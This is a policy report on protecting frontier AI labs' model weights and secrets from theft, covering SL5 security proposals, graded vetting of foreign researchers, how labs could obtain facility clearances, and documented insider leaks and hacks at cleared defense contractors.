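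Under SL5, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and training one model across distant sites might become impractical. To limit this disruption, the Task Force asks labs to prepare now and switch to SL5 only when they need it. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national program to speed up the necessary work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

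Waiting is risky, since a lab that switches too late may already have had its model stolen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current course, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready as an option by 2028 or 2029, which is sooner than is likely according to *AI Security Priorities*.

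People who would have to apply the draft contributed to it. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse the result. The acknowledgments also list three people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*, so many supporters of clearances, government sites and SL5 see these measures as complementary.

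### Vet by risk and accept limits

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the SL5 Task Force's goal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where one heading reads "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible". They want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model out of conviction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

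Supporters of this position doubt that a lab could shut out a superpower and still compete. Closing every route for espionage could take years. Many researchers at US labs are Chinese nationals who would struggle to get clearances, and removing them would send their skills abroad. The remaining researchers might have to move to an isolated site, and some would refuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about how rivals would react. They expect major powers to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, and they want rivals to have some view into each other's data centers. A sealed American project could look like a bid for dominance and provoke an attack.

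Unlike the SL5 Task Force, they also consider a public leak worse than theft by China. If China stole a model, one more government would have it, but if an employee published the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, every terrorist group could get a copy and nobody could take it back. Some people in AI believe the technology should be open to everyone or that AI systems should be free, so a lab has to consider leakers whom no foreign government has recruited.

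Their recommendations are modest. Labs should limit access to the weights, set up insider-threat programs and adopt basic habits such as locking screens. A lab could also announce that its weights contain hidden backdoors, truthfully or as a bluff, to make a thief wary of using them. Governments should share intelligence about hackers, tell labs when a fired employee of another lab posed a high security risk, and loosen the laws that restrict background checks.

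They accept that a rival superpower may steal the models. They would have the United States compete with China over chips and drones rather than try to be the only country with capable AI. This reasoning is more persuasive against a crash program to reach SL5 than against partial improvements. A lab that cannot stop every Chinese operation can still make theft slower, rarer and easier to detect, and delay is valuable when a model stays at the frontier for only a few months.

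*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), by Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, published in Just Security, offers a more detailed way to keep foreign researchers. It responds to a June 12, 2026 Commerce Department order to Anthropic, which required a license before any foreign person, including one inside the United States, could use the company's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on June 30 after negotiations. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US labs from frontier models, according to a report the article cites.

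Export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Defense, chip and aerospace companies manage this through technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. Just Security recommends similar plans for AI labs, but with logs of what people ask internal models and what the models answer. Logging who opens a file, as other companies do, would miss controlled information that a model produces but that was never in a file.

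Vetting would become stricter as a person's access became more dangerous:

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and a check against government watch lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing models for help with weapons or hacking | A review of travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | Something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

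At each of these levels, the reviewers would look at a researcher's contacts and conduct, as US arms-export rules already allow in some cases, and nationality alone would not decide the outcome.

State law complicates such checks. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, the employer must tell the person about the inquiry and offer a copy of the report. That is awkward when the report covers suspected ties to a foreign intelligence service. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then rely on a judgment without seeing the reasons for it. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies.

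Some people would still lose access. Chinese nationals need individual licenses to work with certain controlled technology, and US policy is to refuse them military technical data altogether. A lab might have to keep them out of tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, but could let them do other work. The article accepts this as a much smaller loss than excluding foreigners generally. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, it does not say that labs should give up on stopping a superpower. It cites the SL5 draft as a model for graded vetting.

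Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives evidence for both halves of this argument. China has tried to bring AI researchers home with rewards, through its Thousand Talents Program, and with coercion, through an operation called Fox Hunt. Labs therefore have good reason to look at employees' foreign ties. But Lohn adds that American policies that repelled foreign talent helped China's recruiting, so a crude response to the threat can help China.

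### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that evidence could settle. One is how many of a lab's leading researchers, founders and investors could qualify for a clearance. If nearly all could, clearing labs the way the government clears contractors would cause little disruption. If many could not, a lab would have to choose between getting a clearance and keeping people it depends on. Government-run sites would face the same choice unless they admitted people whom the contractor system turns away.

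All four approaches rely on vetting to some degree. Proponents of clearances assume that a deeper investigation finds people whom an ordinary check misses. Thiergart and colleagues are less confident of this, so they require two people for sensitive operations. If most malicious insiders pass their initial checks honestly and turn later, monitoring after hiring and rules that stop anyone from acting alone will do more good than a deeper investigation before hiring.

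Belfield expects strict security to slow research badly, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The SL5 Task Force hopes that good engineering can reduce the slowdown, though a mock data center cannot show how well hundreds of researchers would work under its rules for years. The size of the slowdown matters more in AI than in most defense work, because a lab delayed by a few months can lose its lead.

The value of government enclaves depends partly on how much of a model's training data can be recovered from its weights. If a model trained on secret files can reproduce them, it needs the same protection as the files, and the lab could not safely take it back to its own offices. If little can be recovered, the files could stay in the enclave while the trained model moved more freely. Either way, weights trained only on commercial data would still be worth stealing.

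The four approaches also protect different things. Enclaves protect the government's documents, the SL5 draft concentrates on weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a public release. Research ideas may be harder to protect than any of these. RAND points out that a lab can keep its weights on a few secure servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A cap on outgoing data would stop someone from copying a large model but not from describing how to build one. If rivals most need those methods, a lab's security depends more on whom it employs and what each employee knows than on the security of the rooms where it keeps the weights.

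## Whether a frontier lab can qualify as a cleared contractor

A frontier lab can probably get a facility clearance. On the public record, nothing in the ownership or management of OpenAI or Anthropic looks disqualifying. Clearing the researchers who build the models would be much harder, because clearances go almost exclusively to US citizens and many leading AI researchers come from abroad. A lab that wants classified work is therefore likely to clear only a small unit.

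### Foreign owners and investors

The government tests whether a foreign interest has power over a company's management that could expose classified information or harm classified work. A foreign interest can hold this power directly or indirectly, through shares or contracts, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. The definition sets no percentage of foreign ownership at which a company fails the test.

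The company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, a certificate with ten questions. It must disclose any foreign person who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares, and any foreign company in which it owns at least 10%. It must also report whether any director or senior manager is not a US citizen, whether at least 5% of its revenue comes from a single foreign customer or 30% from all of them together, and whether brokers hold at least 10% of its voting shares for unnamed owners. It must disclose contracts with foreign firms and debts to foreign lenders whatever their size.

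Answering "yes" leads to further questions but does not by itself disqualify a company. A lab that sells subscriptions worldwide will have foreign contracts and may well pass the 30% mark. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, will also have many shares in brokers' names, as any listed company does. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DCSA weighs the answers together and has broad discretion. If DCSA finds that a company is under foreign influence, the company cannot have a clearance until it adopts measures to address that influence.

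Those measures run from a simple board vote to an arrangement that strips the foreign owner of nearly all control.

| Remedy | When it applies | What changes | Limits on access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor lacks the votes to elect a director | The board formally keeps the investor away from classified information | None |
| Security control agreement | The investor may name a director but does not control the company | Independent American directors and a security committee join the board | None |
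| Special security agreement | The investor owns or controls the company | As above, and the independent directors outnumber the owner's | Top Secret, compartmented and nuclear information may need extra approval |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor owns or controls the company | The owner hands most of its rights to cleared US citizens | None |

The conditions for the first three remedies come from the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, guidance based on a 2009 Pentagon policy. The independent directors must be "completely disinterested" US citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner, according to ISI, a firm that advises defense contractors. Under a voting trust, unlike a proxy agreement, the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees, as DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains. Under either arrangement, the company must be able to operate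 as a viable business independent of its owner.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are American, so the foreign ownership test does not apply to them. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when trading began (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). All of those shares are non-voting.

Several of Anthropic's foreign investors are arms of governments. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds and held about 1% after the listing (Le Fil IA, *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's MGX is also state-backed (Fitzgerald, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, joined the $65 billion round that preceded the listing (Zawya, *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln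 funding round*).

None of these funds is likely to have reached the 5% threshold. The threshold applies to each class of shares, and nearly 30% of Anthropic's stock is nonvoting, so an investor would reach it with about 3.5% of the whole company. At the listing price, that stake would be worth nearly $39 billion. Qatar would have had to buy more than half of the $65 billion round to reach the threshold through that round alone.

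The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private sale at the time of the listing. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares and five other American companies shared the rest with TSMC, so TSMC bought less than 1.5% of the company.

Foreign investors also have little say in who runs Anthropic. A trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company that the seven co-founders organized has 50.1% of the votes on other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A board resolution would probably be enough to address these investors' stakes. But officials also consider whether a foreign government owns any part of a company, and they can look at contracts as well as shares. GIC (2026) led Anthropic's February 2026 round with the investment firm Coatue. Lead investors often negotiate rights to company information, and DCSA would want to see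 any such terms.

OpenAI has a larger foreign shareholder in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that put its stake at about 11% when it completed a $40 billion commitment at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have to report this stake on the form, but the shares do not let SoftBank choose a director, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. If the shares were SoftBank's only tie to OpenAI, a board resolution might again be enough. But SoftBank is also OpenAI's partner in data centers and in a Japanese joint venture, and DCSA would have to judge those contracts together with the shares.

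### Founders and chief executives

Three officials, including the senior manager, must normally be US citizens cleared to the same level as the facility. The company must also list everyone else who can influence its decisions, so that DCSA can decide whether each of them needs a clearance or the board may instead exclude them from access to classified information.

Anthropic's unusual structure would make this list longer than most. The seven co-founders share control of the majority vote, and the trustees choose most of the directors, so DCSA could reasonably ask about all of them. The board could exclude trustees fairly easily because they do not run the business, but not a founder who directs research or sets company policy. If any co-founder is not a US citizen, the company would also have to address that person's share of control.

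A company can also exclude someone from only the higher levels of classification. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives standard wording for this. A founder with a Secret clearance could sit on the board of a company cleared to Top Secret if they had no access to Top Secret information and no position from which to harm the Top Secret work. The senior manager cannot be excluded this way.

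A company can do highly classified work even if its founder lacks access to some of it. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk held a Top Secret clearance but did not have access to some of SpaceX's most sensitive programs. Company lawyers had advised against applying for higher access because officials would then ask about Musk's drug use and contacts with foreigners. SpaceX continued the programs under other cleared managers.

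A chief executive who cannot get any clearance is a bigger problem. The company could name another senior manager for the cleared facility, but that person would need real authority over it, because the rule does not let the senior manager delegate accountability. It could instead put the classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared chief and exclude the parent's executives. If DCSA did not believe the subsidiary's chief was really in charge, the company would have to change its leadership or give up the clearance.

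### Citizenship and foreign-born researchers

Naturalized citizens and dual citizens can get clearances, but permanent residents cannot, however long they have lived in the United States. Investigators also look at a citizen's relatives, property and business ties abroad, and can recommend against clearing someone a foreign government could pressure through those connections.

The main exception for noncitizens is a limited access authorization, which the government can grant when a noncitizen has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable cleared citizen is available. It covers information only up to Secret and excludes nuclear weapons data and intelligence information. The government must also be willing to release the information being shared to the person's home country. A British or Canadian researcher could sometimes meet that condition, but a Chinese researcher almost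 certainly could not.

These rules would probably affect a large part of a lab's research staff. As of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study that Just Security cites. The article also cites a talent tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, according to which 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

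Neither figure gives the share of researchers who could not get a clearance. The 70% includes naturalized citizens, who are eligible, and Americans who studied abroad. The 38% counts people by where they went to college and also covers researchers outside the United States. Labs do not publish their employees' citizenship, so the share at any one company could be well above or below what these surveys suggest.

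Even a modest share of noncitizens would be disruptive if it included people who are hard to replace. A lab can assign citizens to help military users of a finished model, because many engineers can learn that job. But only a few people know how to train the lab's next model. If a classified project needed their help and half of them were noncitizens, the project would have to go ahead with the other half.

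Some citizens may also be ineligible for a clearance or unwilling to apply. Federal law bars agencies from granting a clearance to a current user of illegal drugs, and some researchers would refuse to give the government a detailed account of their finances and personal lives.

### Clearing one part of the company

A lab can set up a subsidiary with its own directors, managers and security staff, and seek a clearance for that subsidiary alone. The parent must normally have a clearance at least as high as the subsidiary's, but DCSA can instead let the two companies' boards exclude the parent from the classified work. The subsidiary hires or borrows the employees who need clearances, and the lab's other researchers do not have to be cleared.

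This arrangement is common among technology companies. Palantir does much of its federal work through a subsidiary called Palantir USG, and Google set up Google Public Sector in 2022 to serve American government customers. OpenAI has a similar unit, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which the Pentagon named as the contractor when it announced a $200 million contract in June 2025. The Pentagon did not say in the announcement which OpenAI entity, if any, held a facility clearance.

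The duties in OpenAI's hiring notice fit this approach. They could include paperwork for accounts on SIPR, the military's network for Secret information, and some government customers might require a polygraph test. These requirements apply to people on particular contracts, and nothing in the notice suggests that OpenAI planned to clear its general research staff.

A small cleared unit solves most ownership and citizenship problems. Noncitizens can keep building the commercial model, and foreign investors can keep their shares in the parent. The unit's cleared employees install the model on government systems, help users and investigate problems that involve classified information.

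Clearing only a subsidiary also leaves most of the lab outside the contractor rules. The government would not vet the researchers who train the model, and DCSA would have no general authority to inspect the computers that hold its weights. A spy in the parent company could steal the model without access to the cleared unit. The NISPOM rule allows a corporate family to run one insider-threat program with a single senior official, so a lab could extend its monitoring to the parent, but the rule does not require this.

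The separation also depends on how much help the cleared unit needs. It can install a finished model with a small staff, but adapting a model to secret data might require frequent help from the people who designed it. Each of them would need a clearance or would have to give advice without seeing the data. The more often the unit needed their help, the less the lab would gain from keeping the unit small.

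### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British. The US government treats a company organized under British law as foreign even if its parent is American. Google can do classified work for the Pentagon through its US business, but it could not share classified documents from that work directly with DeepMind's London staff. The US government would first have to decide to release them to Britain and then send them through approved channels.

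In Britain, the usual clearance for regular access to secret material is Security Check. People with frequent access to top secret material need Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about their private life. Companies that hold such material on their own premises need a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status. As in the United States, a company needs a sponsor.

British vetting does not generally require British citizenship, although some posts are reserved for British nationals. Investigators need records to examine, so they usually expect applicants to have lived in the country for about five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A French or Indian researcher who has worked in London long enough might qualify for some British projects, whereas a permanent resident of the United States would not qualify for an ordinary American clearance.

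Google could therefore employ cleared teams in both countries, each working mainly for its own government. The teams would still share the unclassified model but could not freely discuss what they had learned about it from classified work.

### Time, money and a sponsor

A lab that wants to store and process the most sensitive information in its own offices would probably wait about two years. Top Secret clearances usually take 6 to 12 months, and secure intelligence rooms take 12 to 18. Government approval of a classified computer system averages about two months. These steps would take roughly 20 to 32 months if done in sequence, not counting DCSA's review of the company. A lab could shorten this considerably by preparing the room while its managers waited for their clearances.

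By the time its room was ready, a lab would probably want to use it for a model that did not exist when the lab applied. This is less of a problem if the approval covers the room and the computers, and staff can install a new model without seeking approval again. Hiring delays take longer to fix, since each new employee on a classified project must already have a clearance or wait for one.

Most labs can avoid the longest waits by using someone else's facilities. Their employees can work at government sites, and Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud providers already have accredited data centers. Hiring people who already hold clearances also saves months, though labs must compete for them with other contractors.

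Cost is unlikely to stop a leading lab from qualifying. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033, mostly for computing. A few secure rooms would cost very little by comparison. Slower research would be a larger burden if the lab tried to move its main training work into them.

Even a lab with money and willing staff needs a sponsor to be cleared, and it can lose that sponsor for political reasons. In February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The courts later split over the Pentagon's separate designations of the company as a supply chain risk. Whatever the legal outcome, DCSA would not process a new clearance for Anthropic until an agency stated that it needed the company for classified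 work, even if Anthropic met every other requirement.

### What Palantir and SpaceX had

Palantir and SpaceX both grew from start-ups into major holders of classified contracts. Their experience is encouraging for frontier labs, but both started with advantages the labs lack.

Palantir designed its first product for intelligence analysts. In-Q-Tel, a technology investment fund that the CIA set up, invested early, so the company had a likely government customer almost from the beginning. Its engineers often worked at customers' sites with software that Palantir had written elsewhere. The company could hire for classified work as contracts arrived and sell similar software to businesses through staff without clearances.

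Much of SpaceX's workforce already met the citizenship requirement. US arms-export law covers rockets, so the company generally limited technical jobs to citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees. Permanent residents still could not get clearances, but SpaceX had far fewer ineligible engineers than a company that recruits worldwide. The work was also easy to divide, because most of a rocket is the same whether it launches a spy satellite or a television satellite. Only the staff who prepare a secret satellite for launch need to know about it.

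AI labs recruited the best researchers they could find, whatever their nationality, and sold to the public before they had classified contracts. Like Palantir, they can send cleared engineers to help customers use a finished product. But if the government wants classified information used to develop the model itself, the work is more likely to involve the researchers who are hardest to clear.

SpaceX, which has already been through this process, bought xAI in February 2026. It can offer xAI experienced security officers, managers who know the agencies and an established record with DCSA, so xAI does not have to learn the system from scratch or persuade an agency to work with an unfamiliar company. But SpaceX's clearance does not automatically extend to a separate subsidiary, and the purchase did not make xAI's noncitizen researchers any more eligible.

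## How cleared contractors have lost secrets

Companies that met the government's security requirements have still lost secrets, some to their own employees and some to hackers. The table lists five of the insider cases, from Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 to a prosecution that began in January 2026.

| Person | Employer | Access | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | Booz Allen Hamilton, and Dell before that | Top Secret and compartmented intelligence, with a system administrator's privileges | Up to 1.5 million files, by a congressional count that Snowden disputes |
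| Harold Martin | Booz Allen Hamilton and at least six earlier contractors | Top Secret and compartmented intelligence | Thousands of pages and about 50 terabytes of data, only some of it classified |
| Reality Winner | Pluribus International | Top Secret and compartmented intelligence | One Top Secret report |
| Peter Williams | Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris | The company's isolated network for hacking tools | Eight software components |
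| Aurelio Perez-Lugones (charged) | A government contractor that prosecutors have not named | Top Secret and compartmented intelligence, with a system administrator's privileges | Intelligence reports up to Top Secret |

### Copying on a large scale

Snowden had worked for Booz Allen for less than three months when he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave journalists secret files about National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance. The House intelligence committee later concluded that his mass copying of files began in mid-2012, when he worked for Dell at an NSA site in Hawaii. As a system administrator, he could open far more files than an ordinary user. He collected them with automated download tools and carried them out on portable drives. The public learned he was responsible when he came forward.

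Snowden broke some rules, but others did not yet exist. He had no need to know most of what he copied. The NSA restricted portable drives but allowed exceptions for system administrators, and it did not require a second person to approve large transfers. Contractors did not have to run insider-threat programs until 2016. After the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators, but in August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not fully carried out its reforms or effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

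The government's vetting of Snowden was also poor. USIS, a private company, reinvestigated him for the government in 2011. A federal review found that its investigators had not verified Snowden's account of an earlier security violation and had interviewed few people besides his mother and girlfriend. The Justice Department accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 background investigations without a full quality review, and in 2015 the company gave up at least $30 million to settle the case. Because his reinvestigation was careless, Snowden's clearance is weak evidence of what a thorough one would have found.

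Martin took classified material home from the late 1990s until August 2016, when FBI agents searched his house, shed and car in Maryland. The rules clearly prohibited this, but neither guards at the doors nor repeated background checks stopped him. Politico reported in 2019 that the tip about him came from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company whose researchers had received strange Twitter messages from his account. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the material to anyone. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

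Both men worked for Booz Allen when the government identified them, but they had begun taking files at earlier employers, so the cases are weak evidence that Booz Allen was unusually careless. They worked largely in government buildings on government computers, where the agency controlled the doors, the networks and the records of who copied what. A lab that sends cleared employees to government sites would depend on the same controls.

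### Leaks to reporters

Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist, had worked for Pluribus at an NSA site in Georgia for about three months when she printed a report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. A reporter showed the document to the government to check that it was genuine, and officials noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out. Their records showed that six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. FBI agents arrested her before the article appeared in June 2017. A year later she agreed to 63 months in prison, as The Intercept (2018) reported.

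Winner's job did not require the report, so she broke the need-to-know rule by opening it. But the computer system let her find, open and print it. In practice, access depended on her clearance and her own judgment of whether she needed the document.

According to prosecutors, Perez-Lugones used the same gap. He maintained classified computer systems from a desk inside a SCIF in Annapolis Junction, Maryland, and had held a Top Secret clearance since at least 1995. Johnson (2026), an FBI agent, alleges in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* that Perez-Lugones searched databases of intelligence reports unrelated to this work. He had passed online courses on handling classified information and on unauthorized disclosure in September 2025, and the alleged searches began no later than the following month.

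On October 28, according to the affidavit, Perez-Lugones took screenshots of a Top Secret report, pasted them into an unmarked Word document and printed it. This kept the report's title out of the printing log. Three days later The Washington Post published an article that quoted three of the report's four closing points but not the fourth, which Perez-Lugones had cropped until it was illegible. The FBI links him to five articles, the last published the day after his arrest on January 8, 2026.

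By then investigators had him under surveillance, which showed him copying from a classified screen onto a yellow notepad and leaving with the page. Agents later found a document marked Secret in a lunch box in his car and another in his basement, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*. Prosecutors told a court that he had admitted mishandling classified information and had said he was angry about "recent government activity", as reported in CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026).

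A grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones on January 22 on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) lists no plea or verdict, so the details of what he did remain allegations.

ClearanceJobs credits the insider-risk program that the rules require with detecting him. That may be right, but investigators could instead have worked backward from the articles, as they did with Winner. The Post had been publishing word-for-word quotations for more than two months, and his employer could retrieve copies of everything he printed. Either way, the monitoring did not prevent the first four articles.

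Daniel Hale, a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave a reporter documents about drone warfare, 11 of them marked Secret or Top Secret. He pleaded guilty, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Former intelligence contractor, charged under Espionage Act, changes plea to guilty*). In October 2026 prosecutors charged a CIA contractor, Ian Brinksman, with giving a journalist secrets about Israel and the war on Iran. They allege that she was his girlfriend. *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that a judge released him before trial, which is rare in such cases.

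### Selling to a foreign buyer

The theft at Trenchant is the closest parallel to the theft of an AI lab's model weights. Trenchant makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Many of the tools exploit "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Like model weights, they are digital files that a company creates itself, and a thief who copies them can use them without the company noticing. Prosecutors charged Peter Williams with stealing trade secrets, not with mishandling classified information.

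Trenchant kept its most sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, copied code from the network in Washington and Sydney onto a portable hard drive. He moved it to a personal computer, removed details that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to a Russian broker over encrypted channels. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, says he began in April 2022 and signed his contracts "John Taylor". The contracts promised him more than $4 million.

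Trenchant learned in October 2024, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the employee who ran the company's internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant suspended and later fired another worker, who told TechCrunch that colleagues said the company suspected him of leaking code, which he denies.

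In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. In July he told agents that a thief had probably copied the code from the isolated network to an external device. When they confronted him with evidence later that summer, he admitted that he had copied it this way himself.

As far as anyone knows, the air gap kept outsiders out, but it could not stop a senior employee with network access from copying the code, and no alarm sounded when he did. Trenchant also gave someone with access to the stolen code authority over the investigation. Blocking portable drives or requiring two people for each transfer would have made the theft harder, and an independent investigator might have ended it sooner.

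The Justice Department called Trenchant's owner a "cleared defense contractor", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The case is less informative about clearances for individuals, because Williams is an Australian citizen and could not hold an ordinary American one. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department put the company's loss at $35 million, but the court set restitution at $10 million, Zero Day reported.

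Other contractors have worked directly for foreign governments. In November 2026 Abraham Lemma, an information technology contractor who had worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, the State Department and the Justice Department, admitted conspiring to spy for Ethiopia (Justice Department, *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia*, 2026). The State Department had found signs of his activity in 2023, during a general review of security weaknesses that it began after an Air National Guardsman leaked secrets online.

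One employer noticed the warning signs in time. John Murray Rowe spent nearly 40 years as a test engineer at cleared contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Former Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*. His last employer dismissed him after he broke security rules and asked whether he could get a Russian clearance. The FBI then sent an undercover agent who posed as a Russian contact, and Rowe gave the agent secrets about fighter aircraft. Williams showed his colleagues few such signs.

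### Theft through unclassified networks

Foreign governments can also take sensitive information without recruiting anyone. In January and February 2018, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into the network of a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. They took 614 gigabytes of data, The Washington Post reported that June, citing unnamed American officials. The data included sensor data, part of an electronic warfare library and plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could launch.

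The contractor had kept all of this on an unclassified network. Officials told the Post that the material was highly sensitive and, taken together, could count as classified. The NISPOM rule's safes, SCIFs and approved computers did not protect it because no single file had to be kept in them. The company had to meet the separate, weaker rules for unclassified defense information.

A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about 600 gigabytes, roughly the amount state hackers took from the defense contractor's network in this theft eight years ago. Taking that much from a lab with faster connections and no limit on outgoing data would be easier.

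A second intrusion exposed the clearance system. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran most background investigations at the time. In May 2014, hackers logged in to its network with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a company that conducted background checks for the agency. OPM was already watching another group of hackers and expelled them later that month, but it did not detect the new group until April 2015.

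By then the hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had records on 21.5 million people, 19.7 million of whom had applied for a background investigation. The files included applicants' SF 86 questionnaires and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

The OPM breach was mainly the agency's failure. Its weak security mattered more than the rules at KeyPoint, whose employee's password let the intruders in. OPM's inspector general had warned about the agency's security for years and in late 2014 recommended shutting down systems that lacked valid authorization. Almost none of OPM's users had to log in with a government identity card, a requirement that would have made a stolen password much less useful.

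The theft also shows a risk of clearing AI researchers. A background investigation gathers in one place the facts that a foreign intelligence service would use to recruit or blackmail someone. If the government investigated everyone at a lab who handled weights, it would learn more about them, but anyone who stole the files would get the same information. The government moved most investigations to the Defense Department in 2019, but it still holds the records centrally.

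### From self-certification to CMMC

The Navy theft came weeks after a deadline for protecting the kind of data that was stolen. Companies that held sensitive but unclassified defense information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These included basics such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. By signing a contract, a company asserted that it complied or had a plan to, and the Defense Department rarely checked.

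When officials did check, they found large gaps. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that a small group of contractors it examined did not consistently require multifactor authentication or strong passwords, or fix known weaknesses in their networks. In 2022 a defense official said that only about a quarter of the companies the government had assessed met all 110 requirements. The assessors did not choose companies at random, so the industry-wide share could be higher or lower.

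Late in 2020 the Defense Department began requiring companies to score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud claim. Most wrong scores are probably less extreme, but the case shows that a self-assessment can be far off when nobody checks it.

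The department had announced its certification program, CMMC, in 2019 to audit contractors' security instead of taking it on trust. After contractors complained about the cost, officials cut its five levels to three in 2021. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for routine contract information, and level 2 covers the 110 NIST requirements. Level 3 adds protections against advanced hackers, and government assessors check that these are in place. The department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside audit at level 2.

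The first phase took effect on November 10, 2025. It let officials make a self-assessment a condition of new contracts and required a senior company official to affirm each year that the company still complied. The second phase, now suspended, would have made outside audits the norm for sensitive data from November 2026. Seven years after the program's announcement, most contractors still assess their own compliance. The main change is that a named official vouches for the assessment, which makes a fraud case easier to bring.

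The history of CMMC shows that many companies did not meet the 110 security requirements, although these were public, detailed and part of the contract. A standard for protecting AI model weights would face the same problem unless inspectors had the time and authority to check compliance. Frontier labs have far more money than a typical small supplier, so they have less excuse for failing, but their own compliance reports could still be inaccurate.

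### What known failures can show

Known cases are a biased sample of all thefts, because investigators find some kinds much more easily than others. A leak to a newspaper becomes known when the article appears. Trenchant's loss came to light because a broker was offering the code, and Martin's theft because he apparently sent messages to strangers. A spy who passes documents to a government that never publishes them may leave no such trace.

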